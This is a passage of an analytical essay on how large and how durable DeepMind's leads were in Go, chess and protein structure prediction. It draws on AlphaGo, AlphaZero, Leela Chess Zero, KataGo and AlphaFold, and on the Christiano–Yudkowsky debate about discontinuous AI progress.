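The choice of cases also affects how common large leads appear. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are famous partly because they were so far ahead, and people are less likely to remember any of the teams when several reach a result in the same month. A list of famous victories would therefore contain many large leads even if large leads were rare. As in Hanson's earthquake comparison, finding out how common large leads are requires counting the small ones too.

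## Go: how large DeepMind's lead was and how long it lasted

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more of it. The methods that had worked for chess failed at Go, partly because a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. It is also very hard to write a rule for who is ahead. By 2015 the best programs had reached strong amateur level using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many fast, partly random games (rollouts) from the positions being considered and counts who wins more often.

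### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes them in detail.

DeepMind trained the policy network, which proposes moves, on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. Other research groups had managed 44%. A copy of the network then improved through self-play and beat the original in more than 80% of games.

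DeepMind first trained the value network, which estimates who is winning, on complete human games. Positions from the same game are so similar that the network memorised the results, so the team generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

The tree search combines the two networks. Each simulation starts from the current position and works its way down the tree of possible continuations, at every step picking the move with the highest value of

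Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that included that move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose P is 40% for move A and 10% for move B. Before the search has tried either, A's bonus is four times B's. After the search has tried A three times, the bonuses are equal, and it will try B next unless A's results have been better. At the end of each simulation, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. When its time runs out, it plays the move the search has tried most often.

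AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained on human moves than with the stronger copy trained through self-play. DeepMind guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, hand-designed board features, second network and rollouts, and relied entirely on a single network to judge positions. Its designers still used the board's grid layout and symmetry.

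AlphaGo Zero used tree search during training. The search finds better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The next search then starts from a better network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the new network design separately, on a fixed set of games. Switching to a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A large part of the improvement therefore came from residual networks, a design Microsoft had already published.

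After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and the table includes its rating.

| Version | Main result | Hardware while playing | DeepMind's Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
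| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017; 3–0 against Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, published October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Most laboratories train neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the drop in hardware use to better chips and, more recently, better algorithms. The score against Ke comes from a University of Alberta course timeline.

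Fan Hui also played five informal games against the first version, with less thinking time, and won two. The 327-point rating gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master at the top of the table is plausible, since it corresponds to an expected score of 87% and AlphaGo Zero scored 89%. The 1,119-point gap between Master and AlphaGo Lee is harder to trust, because ratings that far apart depend on very few losses.

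### The field that AlphaGo left behind

Before announcing AlphaGo, DeepMind ran a tournament against the strongest programs it could get. The best two, Crazy Stone (rated 1,929) and Zen (1,888), were commercial. The best open-source programs, Pachi and Fuego, were rated 1,298 and 1,148. AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 2,890 and won 494 of 495 games. The version that ran on many machines was rated 3,140 and didn't lose to any other program.

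DeepMind's lead was 961 Elo points when AlphaGo ran on one machine and 1,211 when it ran on many. Even the single machine was more powerful than its rivals' machines. It had 48 CPUs and eight GPUs, while Crazy Stone's had 32 CPUs and no GPUs.

One loss in 495 games is too few to measure the gap precisely, so the handicap games are more useful. DeepMind gave Crazy Stone four extra stones at the start, which raised its rating by about 600 points, and AlphaGo still won 77% of the games. Winning 77% corresponds to a rating advantage of 210 points, so these games suggest that AlphaGo running on one machine had a very large lead of about 800 points.

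DeepMind had little serious competition in Go. The papers describing the methods of Crazy Stone, Pachi and Fuego have one, two and four authors respectively, while the AlphaGo paper has 20. Author counts are a crude measure of staff, but a difference this large probably reflects a real difference in team size. Facebook had the money to compete, and its program Darkforest learned to predict human moves. But the Darkforest paper has only two authors, so Facebook was probably not a serious rival in 2015.

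Other teams also had the basic idea. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh independently trained a network to predict expert Go moves at about the same time as DeepMind. DeepMind went much further by adding a value network, search and a great deal of engineering.

### Christiano's estimate, and a problem with its starting point

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano first measured the jump in stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. He put AlphaGo Fan four or five stones above the best program of 2012, a gain close to the trend, and DeepMind's best later system eight stones above AlphaGo Fan. After deducting about three stones for extra hardware, he estimated that DeepMind was roughly six years ahead of the trend.

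Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody could choose, in hindsight, whichever measure made progress seem predictable. He also doubted the eight-stone figure, because he wouldn't have been shocked if even a perfect player couldn't beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones.

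Christiano replied that by a stone he meant 230 Elo points, DeepMind's figure for the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks. His graph of the earlier trend also dated from 2014, so nobody had drawn it to make AlphaGo look normal. He still redid the estimate in Elo.

That version started at 11 years ahead of schedule and fell to between seven and nine with his corrections, but his final best guess was about ten. So Yudkowsky was right that the choice of unit mattered, since changing it moved the estimate from six years to ten. Converting between the units is also uncertain. On the day AlphaGo Zero's paper came out, the Go forum user pookpooi (2017), in *AlphaGo second paper released*, put AlphaGo Zero ten amateur ranks above Crazy Stone, whereas dividing the Elo difference by 230 gives 14 ranks.

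Christiano's calculation may also start from the wrong year. His "2012 system" seems to be Crazy Stone, because AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929, close to the 3,200 points in his estimate. But Silver and colleagues tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If his number came from their test, 16 years' worth of progress took two years, and the uncorrected result is about 14 years ahead of schedule instead of 11.

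Before redoing the calculation, Christiano described the jump as about five years over the nearest competition. A trend line doesn't establish that, because the rate of 200 points a year came from small teams that had never seen a system like AlphaGo. After January 2016, rivals knew the approach worked and could read how DeepMind had done it, and some had far more money than the earlier Go programmers.

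### Fine Art, DeepZenGo and the open reproductions

The Chinese internet company Tencent built Fine Art, and DeepZenGo added deep learning to Zen. There is little evidence about when they caught up. In October 2017, a forum user called pookpooi guessed that both were within one stone of AlphaGo Lee, which allows for either program being slightly weaker. If that is right, two teams had roughly reached AlphaGo Lee's level within 19 months of the match in Seoul, and before AlphaGo Zero's method was public. Neither program was open, so outsiders could not check how it worked or how much computing its developers had used.

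Reproductions of AlphaGo Zero are much better documented. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017 without the backing of a large company, and volunteers generated its self-play games on their own graphics cards. By April 2018 it was the strongest open-source Go program, but Facebook's ELF OpenGo then beat it by 980 games to 18, a difference of about 700 Elo points.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook built its Go program from DeepMind's papers. The prototype won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. It used a single GPU and 50 seconds a move, while the professionals had no time limit. Facebook released the code and trained model on 2 May 2018, less than seven months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero.

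The team had changed the code during the prototype's training, so nobody could repeat that run exactly. They trained a new model from scratch on 2,000 GPUs. The new model reached superhuman strength in nine days, and its final version was about 150 points stronger than the prototype. Like AlphaGo Zero, it was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners meet early, and it never fully mastered them.

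DeepMind's papers had left out several settings, including one that controls how widely the search explores. Tian and colleagues had to choose their own values and test which ones mattered. Such unpublished know-how might have protected DeepMind's lead, but lacking it delayed Facebook by months at most.

Tencent's PhoenixGo and two other open programs, AQ and MiniGo, also reached about the same strength as Leela Zero. Plaat lists PhoenixGo's trained network as available for download.

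### How the cost fell

Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged that February that most researchers would be unable to reproduce its results even with the code, because they couldn't afford the computing. The same month David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, published the first version of *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a paper on his program KataGo. The paper (Wu, 2019) compares the computing used to train KataGo with that used for Facebook's ELF OpenGo and for AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. The KataGo figures come from the paper's 2020 revision.

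| Program | Chips for self-play | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

A TPU-year and a GPU-year are different amounts of computing, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computing used to train ELF OpenGo and was slightly stronger. It won 239, 246 and 254 games in three 400-game matches between the two, which puts it 69 to 96 Elo points ahead.

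The saving came from several changes. KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of its moves and played the others quickly, so it finished more games with the same amount of computation. It also learned to predict which player would own each point of the board. It could therefore learn from a loss which area it had misjudged, whereas AlphaZero learned only the result. Wu removed six such changes one at a time in shorter runs and found that each had sped up learning by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65. Multiplied together, the six factors come to about nine. He thought the true figure was higher and attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering.

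This fits Hanson's picture of progress through many small improvements much better than AlphaGo Zero did. One of the six changes put some Go-specific features back into the program, which alone made learning about 1.55 times faster. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a program could do without human knowledge of Go, but some of that knowledge was still useful to anyone with limited computing power.

Leela Zero, a volunteer project, also kept improving. Its later networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo, although they were larger and had learned partly from games generated by the ELF networks that Facebook had released.

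### Why nobody could play AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published game records but not the program or its trained parameters, so no rival could arrange a match. Comparing published ratings doesn't solve this problem, because DeepMind anchored its scale to Fan Hui's rating and then measured the later versions mostly against each other.

Tian and colleagues also showed how self-play inflates ratings. They rated their own model twice, once by comparing successive versions 50,000 training steps apart and once by comparing versions 25,000 steps apart. The shorter interval gave the same networks higher ratings. Self-play ratings also did not reflect a stretch of training in which the model got worse, because each version only had to beat the one just before it.

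Games against people could not show which program was stronger either, because ELF OpenGo and AlphaGo Master had both won all of theirs. Doubling the amount of search made ELF OpenGo about 200 rating points stronger, so even a direct match would have required an agreement about hardware.

Facebook called its final model "arguably comparable" to the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for three days. A forum post in *AlphaZero paper published in journal* puts that version at about 4,350 on DeepMind's scale, some 800 points below the version that trained for 40 days. Leela Zero and KataGo may well have closed that gap later, but there is no match that would show when.

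### Whether nobody else could build it

Because of these missing matches, most of the catch-up times are upper limits.

| DeepMind's result | Evidence that a rival had matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, public in January 2016 | Forum estimate for Fine Art and DeepZenGo, October 2017 | At most 21 months, if the estimate is right |
| AlphaGo Fan, public in January 2016 | ELF OpenGo's 20–0 against top professionals, spring 2018 | At most 27 months |
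| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version, October 2017 | Facebook's own comparison, February 2019 | At most 16 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version, October 2017 | No direct evidence | Unknown |

Yudkowsky had suggested that Google's chips and DeepMind's expertise might keep other laboratories from building AlphaGo Zero right away. For a rich company, that barrier lasted about half a year. By then, Facebook's prototype, trained on chips that anyone could buy, was within roughly 150 rating points of a model that Facebook considered comparable to the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. For a small team, building something that strong remained impractical for somewhere between one and three years, until KataGo reduced the computing power required.

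The main obstacle to catching up with DeepMind was money. Unlike most university groups, Facebook could afford 2,000 GPUs. Leela Zero's volunteers built a strong program without a corporate budget, but it was still about 700 rating points behind Facebook's when the two played each other.

The first AlphaGo's lead lasted longer, perhaps close to two years, though much of that time may have passed before anyone made a well-funded attempt to match it. DeepMind also helped its rivals by publishing the methods behind both AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo all started from those papers. If DeepMind had kept AlphaGo Zero secret, Facebook would have had to discover the method itself, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

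## Chess: how open projects overtook AlphaZero

In December 2017, two months after publishing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess with a new program, AlphaZero. AlphaZero faced much stronger opposition than AlphaGo had. Chess programs had been improving for decades, and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the human world champion in 1997. By 2017 the best programs mainly competed with each other. Stockfish, Komodo and Houdini had taken turns winning the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament that many people treat as the unofficial world championship for chess programs.

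Stockfish is free and open source. At the time, it scored positions with a formula that added up points for material, king safety, pawn structure and many other features its developers had chosen. It searched with alpha-beta, a method that abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero only about 60,000, but AlphaZero's neural network was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

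AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours of self-play and passed Stockfish after four. The self-play used as many TPUs as it did for Go and took about five TPU-years of computing.

### Two matches against Stockfish

DeepMind reported two main matches, both against Stockfish 8, the 2016 TCEC champion. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described the first in a 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and the second in a 2018 *Science* paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

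| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB of hash memory | 44 processor cores, as in TCEC |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Score | 64–36 | 574.5–425.5 |
| Elo difference | 100 | 52 |

The last row comes from turning the Elo formula around. If *s* is the share of the points that a player scores, the rating difference is

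d = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

In the second match, *s* was 0.5745. Dividing 0.5745 by 0.4255 gives 1.35. The base-10 logarithm of 1.35 is 0.130, and multiplying that by 400 gives a difference of 52 Elo points. With 1,000 games, the sampling error is about eight points either way, provided the games were independent.

Stockfish's developers had good reasons to distrust the first match. Tord Romstad, one of the program's original authors, listed them for Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish normally spends extra time on critical moves, but the match gave it a fixed minute per move. The version was a year old and ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested. It also had too little hash memory, where the program stores positions it has already evaluated, though the programmer H. G. Muller estimated that this weakened Stockfish by only 10 to 16 Elo points (Muller, *AlphaZero Chess is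 not that strong*).

The second match fixed the time control and used a standard TCEC hardware setup. DeepMind also ran shorter tests against the latest Stockfish version as of January 2018 and against a version with an opening book, a library of prepared first moves. AlphaZero won all of these tests, although *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) notes that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of its time.

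AlphaZero was clearly stronger than Stockfish 8, but there is no agreed way to compare its four TPUs with Stockfish's 44 ordinary processor cores, and DeepMind ran every match itself. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had complained that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. His description fit the training but not the match. DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), compares each TPU to a high-end graphics card that anyone could buy.

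Another doubt concerned the openings. Two programs that start every game from the normal position tend to play similar games, so TCEC makes them play from a varied set of positions. DeepMind released 100 games played from TCEC's 2016 positions. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (shrapnel and Laskos, 2018), Kai Laskos counted 17 wins for AlphaZero, eight losses and 75 draws, a lead of 31 Elo points. Stockfish 8 had beaten Houdini by the same score in the 2016 TCEC final.

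Laskos guessed that Stockfish 10, already available when the *Science* paper came out, would be about level with AlphaZero from those positions. Another forum member replied that Stockfish 9 was about 30 points stronger than Stockfish 8, yet AlphaZero had beaten both by the same margin. If strength isn't transitive here, Stockfish's gains against its own older versions are weak evidence of how it would do against AlphaZero.

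### Why the lead was so much smaller than in Go

AlphaGo led the best rival Go program by about 800 rating points, even after allowing for the problems with large rating gaps, while AlphaZero led in chess by 52. Chess and Go are both narrow, so Hanson's argument from breadth allows a large lead in either. Christiano's argument from investment correctly predicts a smaller lead in chess, where programmers had been finding improvements for much longer.

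Draws make leads in chess look smaller. Many experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, in which case even a perfect player could not win every game against a very good one. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner. Leaving out the draws would raise its lead from 52 Elo points to 565.

Shogi, or Japanese chess, has few draws, so it helps separate the effect of draws from that of prior investment. AlphaZero scored 91.2% against Elmo, the world champion program of 2017, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Shogi programmers had their own annual championship and used search methods similar to Stockfish's, so DeepMind faced established competitors. But shogi programs had only recently started beating human champions and may have had more room to improve. The result suggests that draws account for much of the difference in lead between chess and Go, though prior investment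 may still account for some of it.

### Leela Chess Zero

In December 2017, Romstad suggested that volunteers with a large network of computers might be able to build something like AlphaZero. A month later, Gary Linscott, another Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero, an adaptation of the Go program Leela Zero. The announcement thread, *Announcing lczero* (Jhoravi, Shawul and colleagues, 2018), includes an early training game in which White moves its king up the board and is checkmated on move eight.

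The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes how the project split the work between volunteers' computers and a central server. Each volunteer's computer downloads the latest network, plays games against itself and uploads the games. The server trains the network on everyone's games and sends out a new version. By June 2025 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games this way.

Leela entered TCEC's lowest division in April 2018, where it lost 25 of its 28 games and won one only because its opponent crashed. By autumn it had finished third in a Chess.com tournament, and in February 2019 it reached the TCEC final.

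| TCEC final | Winner | Wins, draws and losses | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Stockfish | 10, 81, 9 | 3 |
| May 2019 | Leela | 14, 79, 7 | 24 |
| April 2020 | Leela | 17, 71, 12 | 17 |
| July 2020 | Stockfish | 23, 61, 16 | 24 |
| October 2020 | Stockfish, with a neural network | 18, 73, 9 | 31 |
| September 2025 | Stockfish, with a neural network | 36, 43, 21 | 53 |

Leela first beat Stockfish in a main TCEC final in May 2019. It also won a short cup final against Stockfish that month. *TCEC15* (Hernandez and Haworth, 2019) puts the combined score of their first two main finals at 103–97 in Leela's favour.

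DeepMind's preprint was enough to get Leela close to the top. The *Science* paper came out after Leela's third place and mostly corrected details. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists settings that the volunteers had guessed wrong or that DeepMind had not disclosed. For example, Leela's training games had included random moves throughout, so the network learned to expect blunders and was too optimistic about drawn endgames. DeepMind's pseudocode limited the random moves to the first 15. The volunteers had a test version with the new settings ready within days.

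AlphaZero never played Leela, so it is uncertain when Leela caught up. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) reports that one user's tests in December 2018 put a Leela network ahead of Stockfish 9. By February 2019 Leela was level with a Stockfish version newer than Stockfish 10, which Laskos thought was about as strong as AlphaZero. By May Leela was ahead of Stockfish. Catching up therefore probably took between 12 and 17 months.

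That is slightly over the one-year mark at which Yudkowsky's claim about rebuilding would be in doubt, but the rebuilders were volunteers with home computers. They had matched DeepMind's first published result, though not necessarily its best program at the time. When forum members asked Matthew Lai of DeepMind about newer versions, he said he couldn't talk about anything unannounced.

Since 2022, Leela has used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, instead of a convolutional network like AlphaZero's. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring squares. That suits Go, where stones mostly affect the stones next to them, but a chess queen can cross the whole board in one move. A transformer treats the board as a sequence of 64 squares and can relate any two of them directly.

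### Stockfish's neural network

The day after Linscott announced Leela, the programmer Daniel Shawul guessed in the same thread that if Stockfish ever changed its approach, it would replace its evaluation formula with a neural network and keep its search. Stockfish did this in 2020, using a design that Yu Nasu had developed for shogi programs. The design is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

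Stockfish could not simply use AlphaZero's network, because a network that large would have slowed its search enormously. NNUE avoids most of this slowdown by reusing calculations from the previous position.

A simplified version has one input for every combination of piece and square, such as "white knight on f3". There are 12 kinds of piece, counting the colours separately, and 64 squares, which makes 768 inputs. An input is 1 if that piece is on that square and 0 otherwise, so at most 32 inputs are switched on at once. Each input has its own list of weights, and the first layer adds up the lists for every input that is on:

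first layer = constant + sum of the weight lists for the pieces on the board

Now White moves the knight from f3 to e5. The input for f3 switches off, the one for e5 switches on, and the rest stay the same. So the program can take the previous total, subtract the list for f3 and add the list for e5. With 32 pieces on the board, this takes two list operations instead of 32. A capture takes three, because the program must also subtract the captured piece's list. To undo the move, the program reverses these steps.

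Nasu's inputs are more detailed than this and also depend on where a king stands. When that king moves, the program must recompute part of the first layer, but most moves are not king moves. The remaining layers are small enough to compute from scratch each time.

This works well with alpha-beta search, where successive positions usually differ by only a move or two. It also works well on an ordinary processor, which can handle one position at a time with very little delay. Graphics cards are fastest when they evaluate many positions together, but in alpha-beta search the result for one position often determines whether the next is worth examining.

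*Leela Chess Zero*, an amateur history of the project by BugMeLater, puts Stockfish's immediate gain from adding a neural network at 100 Elo points. The gain against Leela was much smaller. Stockfish beat Leela by 24 Elo points to regain the TCEC title in July 2020, before it had the network, and by 31 in October, when it had one. Leela was also using a newer network by then, which may be part of the reason the gain was small.

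The two projects soon started helping each other. BugMeLater dates Stockfish's use of Leela Chess Zero's training data to 2020. The data lets Stockfish's small, fast network learn from the evaluations of a much larger one. In early 2021 the projects announced that they would work together to support open-source programs and open data. That April, the Leela team trained an NNUE network on Leela's games as an April Fools' joke, and noted that almost all the top programs had adopted NNUE.

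### Whether neural networks caused a jump in chess strength

In Christiano and colleagues' 2021 debate, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether neural evaluation would show as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess strength over time. Yudkowsky had no strong opinion, but expected a small jump for Deep Blue and another for "the Alpha series". He didn't remember anyone saying that the chess trend had broken upwards. Christiano linked to a long-running Swedish rating list, but thought its last data point used only the first version of neural evaluation and that a fair test needed at least one more.

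AlphaZero was only slightly ahead of trend. By the forum's estimates, Stockfish gained about 60 points in the two years between versions 8 and 10, or 30 points a year. At that rate, AlphaZero's 52-point advantage over Stockfish 8 equaled about 21 months of progress. The preprint appeared about a year after Stockfish 8, so AlphaZero was roughly nine months early. The 100-point margin from the first match would make it a little over two years early. Both figures are far below Christiano's estimate of about ten years for Go.

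The clearer jump came in 2020. If NNUE added 100 points at once, it was worth about three years of Stockfish's earlier progress. BugMeLater's rounded ratings fit this, rising from 3,200–3,300 for the best programs of 2015 to 3,600–3,700 in 2024, or about 400 points in nine years. Without NNUE's 100 points, the average gain is about 33 a year, close to the earlier rate. These figures are too rough to measure the jump exactly. But they suggest that Yudkowsky was right to expect one, although in publicly available programs it came almost three years after AlphaZero.

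### Stockfish and Leela in 2026

Stockfish has won all 12 TCEC finals since July 2020. In April 2026 it beat a newer program, Reckless, with 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws, while Leela finished third. Leela is still competitive in shorter matches and lost the TCEC cup final that November by only 12.5 to 11.5.

Stockfish has therefore held first place for more than six years against active competition, although anyone can read and reuse its code. But its 63-point margin over Reckless was equal to only one and a half to two years of progress, at 30 to 45 points a year. Rivals can reach the level Stockfish had in 2020, so it stays in front by continuing to improve.

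## Protein structure: the leads of AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE

DeepMind itself arranged AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish, which gave sceptics ample grounds to question the results. In biology, it entered a contest with independent judges and dozens of experienced competitors.

Proteins carry out most of the functions in living cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein can do. An antibody, for example, sticks to a virus only if their surfaces fit together. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids (the sequence) cheaply from DNA, but measuring a structure with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. Protein structure prediction uses a computer to work out the structure from the sequence.

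### How CASP scores a prediction

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the contest in 1994, as The Decoder's *CASP15* recounts. It is called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) and takes place every two years. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve, the organisers send out the sequences, and teams submit predictions, which independent assessors then compare with the measured structures (CASP, 2026). Since the measured structures aren't public when teams make their predictions, nobody can look them up or train a program on them.

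The best-known score is GDT_TS, the "global distance test, total score". Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and count how many amino acids are close to their true positions. They use four cut-offs: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The score is the average of the four percentages:

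GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, the score is 82.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who has competed in CASP, writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that a random prediction has a GDT_TS of about 20, one with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and one with an accurate overall shape about 70. Scores above 90 require nearly all the details to be right. But GDT_TS is an average over the whole protein, so a prediction can score well and still misplace the few atoms that a drug has to touch.

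### DeepMind's first entry

When DeepMind first took part in 2018, most leading methods used evolutionary evidence to infer which amino acids touch in the folded protein. If the amino acids at positions 20 and 87 touch, for example, a mutation at position 20 may break the contact, and a matching mutation at position 87 may restore it. These two positions therefore tend to change together in related proteins from other species. A program can find such pairs by lining up the sequences of many relatives in a multiple sequence alignment.

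Earlier programs mostly predicted whether two amino acids touched. The first AlphaFold predicted how likely each possible distance between them was, then adjusted the shape of the protein chain to fit those predictions as closely as possible. Jinbo Xu, an academic researcher, had independently started predicting distances and published the idea a few weeks before the 2018 results came out, but Xu used only the most likely distance for each pair.

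AlphaFold came first at CASP13. AlQuraishi (2018) estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that it had made nearly two contests' worth of progress in one. However, it was the best method on only about a third of the targets. He attributed about half of the improvement to simple ideas and half to good engineering, and expected academic groups to benefit fairly quickly.

DeepMind's talks at the 2018 conference included enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. Before the next contest, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had published trRosetta, which AlQuraishi describes as very similar to the first AlphaFold. DeepMind's advantage in method therefore lasted less than two years.

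### What AlphaFold 2 did differently

DeepMind then built AlphaFold 2. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes it as "entirely different" from the 2018 version.

AlphaFold 2 starts as earlier programs did, by searching databases for related sequences and for known structures of similar proteins. Those programs then reduced the alignment of related sequences to summary statistics about pairs of positions, and gave their neural networks only those statistics. AlphaFold 2's network receives the alignment itself, and also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. A component called the Evoformer repeatedly updates both, so a pattern in the alignment can change the network's estimate of which positions are close together, and that estimate can change how the network processes the alignment.

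A second component, the structure module, turns the result into coordinates for the atoms. Its design accounts for the fact that rotating or moving a protein does not change its structure. The network then feeds its output back in as input several times to refine it.

AlphaFold 2 produces coordinates directly. Earlier programs predicted distances first, then needed a separate step to find a structure that satisfied as many of them as possible. Predicted distances can contradict each other. For example, if A is 4 Å from B and B is 4 Å from C, then A can't be 12 Å from C. Coordinates avoid this problem because they always describe a possible arrangement in space. DeepMind also trained the whole system together, so training could adjust any part of the network to reduce errors in the final structure.

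AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid. DeepMind's researchers used these estimates to choose between predictions and to notice when something had gone wrong.

Several of these ideas already existed elsewhere. AlQuraishi and a group that included John Ingraham had each built an early system whose parts were all trained together, but neither system could compete with the best methods. AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years on networks that handle rotation, but the computing these networks required had slowed the group down. This supports Yudkowsky's guess that different groups had the pieces of AlphaFold 2 and only DeepMind had put them together.

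### The size of the lead in 2020

CASP announced the results of its fourteenth contest on 30 November 2020. The backbone errors in the table come from DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature*, and the other figures come from CASP's ranking and AlQuraishi's article.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Summed z-score | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| Average z-score per domain | 2.65 | 0.99 |
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
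| Best prediction | 88 of 97 targets | At most 9 of 97 targets |

A domain is a part of a protein that folds more or less independently, and the ranking covers 92 of them. For each domain, a z-score measures how far a group was above or below the average:

z = (group's score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose the average score on a domain is 60, with a standard deviation of 12. A prediction that scores 92 has a z-score of about 2.7, and one that scores 72 has a z-score of 1. These z-scores are close to the actual averages of AlphaFold 2 and Baker's group. According to CASP's *TS Analysis*, the organisers leave out very bad predictions when they calculate the average and standard deviation, and limit how many points a group can lose on one domain.

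A summed z-score of 244 against 91 doesn't mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.7 times as accurate. If the other groups had all scored within a few points of each other, a small improvement could have produced the same ratio. In the example above, a score of 68 would have a z-score of 2.7 if the standard deviation were 3.

AlphaFold 2's scores were also high in absolute terms, with a median GDT_TS of 92.4. It scored above 70 on 87 of the 92 domains and above 90 on 58 of them. DeepMind considers a score above 90 comparable to an experimental result. On some proteins where the next best method scored about 20, no better than chance, AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90. Easy targets don't explain these scores, since the organisers judged the targets harder than those of the previous few contests.

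The median error of 0.96 Å leaves out the 5% of amino acids that fit worst. When AlQuraishi counted the whole backbone, the median was about 1.6 Å. In 2018 he had expected the field to reach 4 Å by 2022 and 1.6 Å only around the end of the 2020s. The second-best group in 2020 roughly matched his forecast, while AlphaFold 2 was close to ten years ahead of it. This is only one expert's forecast, but he had worked on the problem for years and had just seen DeepMind win when he made it.

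Baker's group also took third place, with 89.0 points, and the best entry from any other laboratory scored 72.5. Before DeepMind entered, the top groups had often been nearly tied.

CASP let teams adjust their predictions by hand, so DeepMind's researchers could have made up for a weaker program's errors. They intervened on only a few targets, which Jumper and colleagues describe. One was an enzyme 2,180 amino acids long, whose nine parts had an average GDT_TS of 67 when AlphaFold 2 predicted each separately. The researchers predicted the parts again with better alignments and assembled them into a full structure, which raised the average to 85. They then retrained the system on longer stretches of protein. The retrained version averaged 86 without manual intervention.

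### Who DeepMind was up against

CASP's 2020 ranking has 146 entries, although some laboratories made several. AlQuraishi estimated in 2018 that dozens of academic groups, with probably a few hundred researchers in total, were working on the problem. He contrasted this with Go, which only a handful of researchers had worked on. DeepMind's protein structure team had about ten people at the time.

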